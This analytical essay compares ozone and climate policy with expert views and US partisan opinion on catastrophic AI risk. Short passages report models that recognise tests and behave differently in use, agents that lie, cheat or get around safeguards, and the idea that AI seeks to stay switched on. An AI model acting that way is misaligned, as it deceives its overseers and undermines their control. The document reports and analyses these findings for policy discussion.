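The original Montreal Protocol was too weak. EPA officials had said that only an immediate 85% cut in CFCs would stop chlorine from building up, but the treaty required 50%. It succeeded because governments had planned to revise it. Expert panels reported regularly on the science and available technology, and a two-thirds majority could tighten existing limits for every member without new ratification. In 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The list of controlled chemicals grew from eight to more than 90.

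Edward Parson thinks the technology panel deserves more attention than it gets. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology), he recalls early studies estimating that the US could cut its CFC use by at most 25% to 50%, whatever the price. Regulators didn't know enough to contradict the industry. The panel brought in engineers from the companies that used CFCs, who knew which uses they could replace and soon found that they could replace nearly all of them. Robert Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, likewise argues that companies shaped the outcome through their control of the technology and didn't simply adapt to regulations.

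Many writers conclude that ozone was the easier problem. In 2018 Grundmann called it "tame", with a clear solution, and climate change "wicked", with no agreed test of success. In 2002 he had been more sceptical, saying that people tend to call any problem easy once someone has solved it. Benedick (1999), in *Contrasting approaches*, also complained about "revisionists" who dismissed the Montreal Protocol as an easy victory. The record partly supports this objection, since six months before the signing the chairman of the talks thought that cuts of more than 10–20% within a decade were out of reach. Even so, ozone was a much smaller problem, because it involved five chemical firms rather than the world's energy system.

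### Was consensus necessary, sufficient or neither?

Scientific consensus was not enough to produce action. Australia and Canada dropped their carbon prices when the science was at its strongest, and Carney and Badenoch both accepted the science. European governments resisted CFC controls even though they had the same scientific assessments as the Americans.

Whether consensus was necessary depends on what scientists had to agree about. Benedick calls international scientific consensus "essential" to the Montreal Protocol, but he also says that the case rested on unproven theories. These views are compatible because scientists had agreed that CFCs were a credible danger, but not that the damage had started. American law required no more than a credible danger, since the Clean Air Act had let the EPA regulate any substance it could "reasonably" expect to harm the ozone layer since 1977. Climate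 policy followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Germany set its first CO2 target in 1990, and governments opened the talks that led to Kyoto in 1995, although strong consensus was still years away, as Perlo (2025) points out in *After Paris*.

So governments needed a credible warning from scientists, and some acted on one without near-unanimous agreement that people had already caused the harm. Grundmann goes further and calls the pursuit of consensus "somewhat counterproductive" for climate policy, because IPCC scientists kept to cautious joint statements and left the public argument to sceptics. As evidence, he counted newspaper stories around four climate conferences and found much more coverage in Germany than in the United States. But Germany hosted two of the four, and he admits the lesson is speculative.

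Consensus seems to have helped most where governments already had a working policy that they could tighten. Proof that CFCs were destroying ozone came six months after the Montreal Protocol, and within three years governments had used that proof to turn the protocol's 50% cut into a phase-out. When the IPCC called human influence on the climate "unequivocal" in 2021, the EU already had a carbon market, and it lowered the market's cap in 2023. The United States had no national limit on emissions to tighten.

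## What do AI experts agree on?

In 1987 nearly all ozone specialists accepted that CFCs were a credible danger, although nobody had yet shown that the damage had begun. Experts on AI agree less than that about catastrophic AI risk, which is the possibility that advanced AI causes very large-scale harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. But the answer depends on which of four claims is meant:

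1. AI systems will keep getting more capable quickly.
2. Current systems already show dangerous behaviour.
3. A catastrophe is reasonably likely.
4. A particular policy is the right response.

Most AI researchers accept the first claim, and they seldom dispute the observations behind the second. They disagree widely about the third. On policy, they mostly agree on transparency and more safety research, but on little else.

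### Fast progress, with no agreed date

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of its October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading venues. 60% said their own area had progressed faster in the second half of their time working in it, and 17% said the first half. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year earlier, the forecast had given 2060 as the date for the same chance.

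The date depends heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116. The combined answer was 17 years away among respondents who named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and 34 years away among those who gave the chance for fixed years. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

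The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of experts alongside "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a recent version of the set soon after the survey closed. Forecasters don't always underestimate progress, though. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that a different group had been about right on benchmarks in 2025.

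Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers expected AI to get better at coding and maths and eventually to develop AI itself, but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The sample does not represent the whole field well, because only 25 of the 182 people invited were interviewed, and the team found many of those it invited through papers on self-improving AI or through personal contacts.

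### What current systems do

Public arguments about extinction from AI seldom stem from disagreement about what AI does today. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast and find where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. On existential risk, statements of current fact made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements, those that didn't follow from another disagreement. Claims about causes made up 40% of the root disagreements, and forecasts made up 26%.

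The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree on the current state of the technology, and both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects capabilities to grow gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee the permanent safety of a system that keeps modifying itself, and that people would get no second chance. Both were speaking as podcast guests, who aren't a representative sample of experts, but an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months also found that they differed mainly over causes and forecasts.

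### How likely is a catastrophe?

AI Impacts asked everyone in its 2023 survey about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better than people. It also asked each respondent one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
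| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the median estimate for the loss-of-control question was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the answers are too sensitive to wording to be precise measurements.

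Other groups give very different estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of about 50% among people who had come to hear a talk on the subject and were asked a question worded almost the same as the second one in the table. In another Forecasting Research Institute survey, from 2023, a change of wording changed respondents' estimates of an existential risk by a factor of 750,000, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025).

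Researchers look much less worried about existential risk when they are asked an open question. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Only 3% named existential risk (Intelligibberish, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*, 2026). In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that surveys that ask for probabilities hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are.

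The two results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about harms that are more likely. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same of AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses.

Critics also doubt that AI Impacts reached a fair sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many had an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines better than humans at every task.

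In *FAQ*, Grace (2025) replies that the invitations obscured the topic and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Even if everyone who dropped out had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%. That calculation accounts for people who dropped out, but not for people like Dietterich who never started. The survey's response rate was 15%, compared with 4% for the UCL survey.

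A low response rate matters less when nearly everyone who replies gives the same answer. Few of the climate authors whom John Cook and colleagues invited to rate their own papers did so, but nearly all the rated papers that took a position agreed. The AI researchers who replied disagreed with one another, so a higher response rate would not reveal a consensus unless those who did not reply were far more united.

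### Why a median of 5% is not a consensus

If 11 experts all put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, the median and the mean are both 5%. If five of them say 0.1%, one says 5% and five say 40%, the median is still 5%, but only one expert believes it, and the mean is 18.7%. The AI Impacts results look more like the second case, since the mean was three times the median on the question that 1,321 people answered. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that individual estimates range from effectively zero to near certainty.

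A scientific consensus has to rest on evidence that specialists have examined, so even 11 identical guesses wouldn't amount to one. When the IPCC attributed most of the warming to humans, it could cite fingerprint studies. Researchers have no comparable measurements from which to determine whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% or 20%.

The survey's respondents come closest to agreeing that the risk is too large to ignore. In 2023, 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, including almost half of those who thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one. That 58% is a majority, but it isn't close to unanimous. Few people would cross a bridge if engineers gave it the same odds of collapsing, but engineers could base their estimate on tests and past collapses, and AI researchers have little comparable evidence.

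The survey by Krista Myers and colleagues showed that Earth scientists agree more about the cause of warming the closer their work is to the question. Severin Field found a partial parallel when he surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper on why they disagree. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with concepts like "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of those surveyed had heard of it, though 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

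This could mean that studying the arguments makes people worry, or that people who already worry are more likely to study them. It is also unclear whose expertise counts most. Grace and colleagues point out that AI researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and superforecasters gave much lower estimates. Company researchers see unreleased systems before academics do, but their employers sell those systems.

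### Some agreement on policy

In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016. They disagreed about how fast AI should advance. When asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress.

Opinion may have shifted since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The 2023 question didn't offer stopping as an option, so comparing the two results can't show the size of any shift.

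In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The letter shows that many insiders are concerned, but not what share of them agree, because nobody counts the people who read it and chose not to sign.

Field and colleagues found that almost all of their 25 interviewees favoured transparency-based measures, but they were split on whether governments should set "red lines", limits that trigger a strong response if a developer crosses them. Employers' interests may explain some of the differences among researchers. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in the UCL survey, 25% of researchers in industry thought companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public.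 Academics were even more likely than the public to want companies to get permission from the creators first.

### Bodies modelled partly on the IPCC

The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in 2023. According to Bommasani, 96 experts worked on the 2025 edition, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its main purpose is to summarise the evidence for policymakers, and it doesn't recommend particular policies. Its writers can use work that hasn't been peer reviewed if they judge it good enough, which helps them keep up with a fast-moving field.

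More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, published in February with the backing of over 30 countries and international organisations, including Britain, China and the EU. The United States had supported the first edition but declined to back this one.

The 2026 edition concludes that AI systems have kept improving, especially at maths, coding and working on their own, though they still fail at some simple tasks. It also reports that models have become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them, so a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in use. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report says that experts disagree, however, about how likely loss of control is.

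The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They are to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and write a yearly summary that informs policy without prescribing it. The summaries are for UN meetings in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

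Unlike the IPCC, neither body requires governments to approve its summary line by line. This makes them faster and leaves the scientists in control of the wording, but governments can more easily ignore a text they never approved. The lack of American support also matters more than it would for most technologies, because the companies with the strongest models are American.

Bommasani, who wrote his proposal before the UN created its panel, thinks the safety report can record a consensus but isn't designed to create one. He proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, try to build consensus. It could set up a working group that meets all year, invite papers that try to settle disputed questions, and hold debates, surveying the audience before and after. He would start with two technical questions: which tests of AI systems are good enough for laws to rely on, and how to decide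 which models a law covers. On the second, researchers disagree about whether the computing power used in training is a good enough sign of risk.

He expects some researchers to object that policy isn't the conference's business, and replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy. He expects others to say that researchers disagree too much. He answers that climate scientists once disagreed strongly too, and that people with opposing forecasts can still agree on how to measure things. For example, the 2025 safety report found broad agreement that the risks of releasing a model openly should be judged by how much they add to existing risks, even though experts disagree about the amount.

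The proposal would probably work best for questions like these. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that seeking agreement can lead the IPCC to play down extreme possibilities, and says AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. NeurIPS also depends heavily on funding from AI companies, which have a direct interest in what it would conclude. He thinks NeurIPS could manage this conflict of interest much as it already manages those among reviewers.

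### Could a consensus form quickly?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, argued in 2026 that scientific standards of evidence are valuable but dangerously slow for AI. Scientists took roughly 80 years after Arrhenius's 1896 estimate to reach something like a consensus on global warming, partly because they require strong evidence before accepting a claim. METR found in an experiment that AI tools from early 2025 made some programmers slightly slower. When Cotra's colleagues tried to test tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because participants dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid working without AI.

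But fast progress also produces evidence quickly. Researchers used to argue about whether people would build AI agents, connect them to the internet and let them run unsupervised, and people have since done all three. Thousands of public examples show agents lying, cheating or getting around safeguards to complete a task. Cotra concedes that the evidence will almost certainly never be as strong as it is for greenhouse gases, but she thinks it could still support a consensus strong enough to justify serious technical standards before it is too late.

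The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past cases or accepted theory to work from, so they rely on judgement, and there is hardly any evidence of whose judgement is good.

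A small calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5% and another puts it at 0.1%. If the century passes safely, the evidence favours the second forecaster by a factor of

0.999 / 0.95 = 1.05

After waiting more than 70 years, someone who began by trusting the two equally would now favor the second by only 51% to 49%.

This is a strong argument against basing a law on a 5% figure, but it counts equally against assuming that the risk is close to zero. It also doesn't apply to most of what Cotra hopes experts will agree on, because researchers can check whether a model cheats on a test, or whether a safeguard stops it, without knowing the probability of extinction.

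In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which transformed society over decades because people and organisations took time to adopt it. They recommend making society more resilient, which would be useful under a wide range of forecasts.

AI experts seem able to reach a consensus within a few years on how current AI systems behave and how to test that behaviour. They seem much less likely to agree on the chance of catastrophe, because they still disagree about the underlying mechanism, including whether more capable systems would escape human control at all. Ozone specialists in 1987, by contrast, disagreed about the size of the ozone loss but hardly at all about the chemistry.

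Experiments could narrow that disagreement as long as it is about causes and forecasts. Koçak and colleagues warn that it could become a conflict over identity and values, and new evidence would then persuade far fewer people.

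## Is AI risk becoming a partisan issue?

Most Democrats and most Republicans want the American government to regulate AI more strictly. Support is around 20 percentage points higher among Democrats, who also worry more about AI in general. But the parties are much closer on AI than they now are on climate change.

The gap between the parties' supporters varies across questions about how dangerous AI is, what rules they want, whether they trust AI companies and which party should handle the issue, so no single figure describes it.

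### What the polls of 2026 found

The table covers polls that reported answers by party. Three sets of figures come directly from the pollsters: Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The AP-NORC results come from Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and Politico's come from Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). A Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), gives the Reuters/Ipsos figures, and Axios published the Harris figures.

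| Subject | Poll and dates (2026) | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | Politico, September | At least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 70%* | 60%* | 10 |
| Worry | Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September | The risks of AI are "very serious" | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Worry | AP-NORC, 24–28 September, published in October | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
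| Rules | Annenberg, 17 February–20 March | The government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Rules | Politico, September | AI is now so advanced that development should pause | 58%* | 44%* | 14 |
| Rules | Reuters/Ipsos, six days to 5 October | Support stricter government regulation of AI | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Rules | Reuters/Ipsos, same poll | Support limits on building data centres | 69% | 43% | 26 |
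| Rivalry | Pew, 22–28 June | Extremely or very important that the US leads the world in developing AI | 34% | 54% | 20 |
| Companies | Axios Harris, May | Opinion of AI has become more positive in the past year | 35% | 44% | 9 |
| Companies | Axios Harris, May | OpenAI's reputation score | – | Higher than among Democrats | 12 (1 in 2024) |

(*Politico sorted people by whether they voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024.)

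Small differences between these gaps mean little. Annenberg interviewed 646 Democrats and 519 Republicans, and weighting the answers to match the population multiplied the variance by about 1.68. The margin of error on its 24-point gap is therefore

1.96 × √(1.68 × (0.77 × 0.23 / 646 + 0.53 × 0.47 / 519)) = 0.07

or 7 points either way. A gap of 24 points in March and 19 in October is no evidence that the parties are converging, especially as the pollsters asked different questions.

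Wording has a large effect on the partisan gap in worry about AI. In the same month, Politico found a gap of 10 points and YouGov found one of 24. Many Republicans seem to accept that AI could be catastrophic without calling its risks "very serious". In Politico's poll, the most alarmed group was the 17% who were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, and Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to be in it.

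Republicans and Democrats disagree about whether the government has regulated AI enough, but few in either party think it has regulated AI too much. In the Annenberg survey, 39% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats called the amount of regulation about right, while 7% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats said there was too much.

The parties are further apart on AI issues that overlap with older political disputes. Labow reports that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation, but they differed much more over limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), a summary of the Politico poll, reports that Trump's voters stand out for the weight they put on staying ahead of China. Age matters even more than party in views on American leadership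 in AI. Pew Research Center found that 56% of people aged 65 and over thought it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

Opinion of AI companies has shifted fastest. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The partisan gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X have also widened. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, told Axios that Big Tech had leaned left in its surveys for a decade and that AI companies, except Anthropic, had now shifted to the right.

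Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a partisan gap of 1 point. It angered the Trump administration this year by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That may be why it lacks the extra goodwill that Republicans now give its competitors, though one yearly score isn't enough to prove it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, a share too large to come from one party.

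### Why two polls disagreed about which party was ahead

In a New York Times and Siena poll published on 15 September, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. AI was the only issue on which Republicans led, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). A week later, Rasmussen Reports said in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* that Democrats had a "significant advantage".

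A two-point lead is within the margin of error, so the Times had in effect found a tie. Rasmussen's result could then have tilted towards Democrats because it interviewed only likely voters, and Democrats were paying more attention to the coming midterm elections. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) found for Pew, in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, that in July 39% of Democrats had thought a lot about the election, compared with 22% of Republicans.

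Rasmussen also interviewed voters on 16–17 and 20 September, after the Times had published. Around then, an Anthropic researcher quit and accused the company of "gambling with our lives"; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down together; and Trump attacked the "doomers" online. Voters had more time to absorb this news before Rasmussen interviewed them.

Such nudges can change the result because most voters have no firm opinion of the parties on AI. When AP-NORC let people answer that they trusted neither party, 39% did, while 23% preferred Democrats and 21% Republicans. Daniller and colleagues found that 51% agreed with neither party's AI policies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle AI better. In the Times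 poll, 82% of voters named a party, but many of those preferences were probably weak.

Answers become much more partisan when a question names politicians. Annenberg asked its survey respondents whether Harris would have regulated AI better or worse than Trump. Among Democrats, 73% said better, and among Republicans, 68% said worse. Even so, 22% in each party thought she would have done about the same, at least three times the share who said so about immigration.

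Many Republican voters have not adopted Trump's position on AI. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure. Republicans also prioritized safety over innovation in AI by 73% to 18%, similar to Democrats. The results list no sponsor, so the poll may come from a group with a stake in the answer, and the choice between "safety" and "innovation" leaves out trade-offs that would divide people more. But Trump's AI policy is also unpopular in other polls. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 26% of registered voters approved of it in November.

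### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

On AI, politicians have been less predictable than their parties' reputations suggest. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the moratorium wanted to spare companies from complying with as many as 50 sets of rules. Opponents replied that Congress had no national rules to replace the state laws.

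In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money so that it could qualify for a budget bill under the Byrd rule. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican whose home state of Tennessee had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version and then abandoned it. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to delete the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

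The vote makes senators look more united than they were. Cruz voted to delete his own proposal once it was clear that it would lose, and other Republicans who voted with him still wanted a single national standard. The 95 to 0 vote against Kyoto's terms in 1997 exaggerated agreement in the same way.

Supporters of the moratorium soon tried again to have federal law pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. After Republican leaders failed to attach a pre-emption measure to the annual defence bill in late 2025, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. A president can't cancel state laws on his own, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with burdensome AI laws, and asked officials to draft a pre-emption law for Congress. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, was among those who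 objected.

By early October 2026 Congress had still not passed a law regulating AI, according to 商傳媒. Trump had just announced that several leading developers would follow safety principles voluntarily. The principles include independent audits but don't specify what happens to a company that breaks them.

Voters don't seem attached to state regulation for its own sake. Annenberg found that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI and 15% wanted the states to, a share that was the same in both parties. Most also thought the government had regulated too little, so these results don't show that they want pre-emption without federal rules. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports strong support for regulation and says that people would vote against candidates over the issue. The institute says it tried to word its questions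 neutrally, but it had publicly warned against pre-emption before it ran the poll, so its results deserve less weight than those in the table.

Both parties are divided. Trump wants to build AI as fast as possible. Rothschild describes other Republicans' views as more nuanced and says Democrats lack a common plan. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders have called for federal action. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory federal testing of the most advanced systems. Among Democrats, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill from his own party in 2024, and Governor Jared Polis of Colorado supported the moratorium that every Democratic senator voted to delete.

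### What turns an AI bill into a party fight

State legislatures took up AI before Congress did. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022 for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They also followed AI bills through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

Most legislators surveyed in both parties called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern (76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans). Overall, 65% wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no significant difference by party. But 67% of Democrats favoured formal regulation, while most Republicans preferred looser oversight and only 38% favoured formal regulation. The parties also disagreed about particular uses, such as police use, where half of the Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

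Jacobson and colleagues identify four triggers that can make an AI bill partisan: how its sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing area of policy the bill falls into.

Idaho's bill concerned software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. It originally required proof that the software was free of bias, and legislators argued about whether racial bias existed. After the Republican sponsor replaced that requirement with one that the public be able to inspect how the software worked, the bill passed unanimously.

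In Illinois, the choice of policy tool mattered more. A 2019 law, supported by both parties, required employers to tell job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess interview videos. Two years later, an amendment required some of these employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. The amendment carried no penalty, but a small group of Republicans voted against it because they considered it a burden on business.

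Colorado passed one AI law on a party-line vote and another with some Republican support. The first was a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations opposed it, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The next year six academics spoke or wrote in favour of a bill restricting facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed it. Some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill. It covered schools as well as the police, which helped keep it from becoming another argument about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic "subsystem shopping", meaning that sponsors attach a new issue to the policy area with the most favourable politics.

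Businesses can also help persuade Republicans to support AI regulation. A trade group for bail insurers helped draft Idaho's bill because software that led judges to release more people without bail would have taken customers from its members. As more businesses feel threatened by AI, some will have a concentrated interest in regulating it.

The survey is weak evidence about legislators in general, since only about 2% of those invited took part and the sample included about 43 Democrats. The case studies cover only bills that became law, so they leave out any that failed because of partisanship, and the two Colorado bills differed in too many ways to isolate one cause. The survey and the bills also predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Jacobson and colleagues think some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accepted light rules to prevent heavier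 ones and Democrats accepted them as a first step.

If the four triggers are right, catastrophic AI risk starts with an advantage because losing control of AI is a new problem that neither party owns, much like the opaque software in Idaho. Its disadvantage is that the proposed remedies, such as licences, compulsory testing or a pause, are the formal kind that divided legislators even in 2021.

### Beliefs that politicians could use

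Fear of losing work to AI is an obvious campaign issue. In November 2023, Sophie Borwein and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how they expected AI to affect jobs, wages and prices. Their study, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, used latent class analysis, which assumes that people belong to a few hidden types, each with a typical pattern of answers, and looks for the types that best fit the data.

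*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes four types of people, grouped by how they expect AI to affect work. "Complementers" expect it to make workers more capable, "substituters" expect it to replace them, a third group doubts it will have the promised effects, and a fourth is unsure. Substituters were more likely to support taxes on automation, strict AI regulation and limits on immigration. Borwein and colleagues conclude that these beliefs already divide voters along party lines and would be easy for politicians to exploit.

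The survey data show divisions that could become partisan, but not which party would take them up. Limiting immigration is a Republican cause, while taxing automation and regulating companies are closer to Democratic ones, so either party could try to win over the substituters. The survey is also three years old, and Dolan (2026) notes in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that opinions could change as people use AI more.

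Politicians may misjudge how voters feel about AI. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared the views of 1,100 local politicians in Canada with those of 5,510 of their constituents. Politicians mostly expected AI to help workers, while citizens were more likely to expect it to replace them, and differences in the make-up of the two groups didn't explain the gap. Where established politicians of all parties are less worried than their voters, an outsider from either side could win support by taking up those worries.

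*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a politician takes up AI. In October and early November 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician, while a control group read none. Everyone then said whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org and whether politicians should intervene.

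| Statement | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene (64% in control group) | Change in share willing to sign a petition (45% in control group) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The statements mostly moved people away from their initial beliefs. For example, optimistic people became more concerned about job losses after reading the pessimistic statement, and pessimistic people became less concerned after reading the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces both mobilization and polarization, which would help explain why parties had mostly avoided the subject.

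The results don't support such a broad conclusion. The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention and didn't make people less willing to sign, so a party that campaigned on protecting workers from AI would have lost nothing. A fictitious politician also can't tell voters what their own side thinks, which is how elite cues seem to have divided Americans over climate. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in the policies they wanted. The statements were also about jobs and the economy, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would respond to a campaign over catastrophic risk.

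### Is AI following the path that climate took?

American voters already differ by party over AI while politicians are still arguing within their parties, the reverse of climate change in the late 1990s, when politicians were dividing and voters still largely agreed. Part of the gap among voters probably reflects a general Republican dislike of regulation. Gallup's early climate questions were about facts, and the nearest equivalent for AI is Politico's question about the danger to humanity. The partisan gap on that question is 10 points, compared with the 4 points Gallup found on warming in 1997 and the 12 it found in 2001. By that rough measure, AI is about where climate change was just before the parties diverged.

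People who expect a similar split can point to Trump, who has given Republicans a much clearer cue on AI than they had on climate in 1997. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, and he cites China as a reason not to slow down. OpenAI's reputation shows that partisan opinion can form within two years. Data centres connect AI to energy and the environment, on which the parties have long been divided. Jacobson and colleagues add that AI companies now coordinate their lobbying more than they did when the first state laws passed, and cite surveys in which the parties have moved further apart on how to govern AI.

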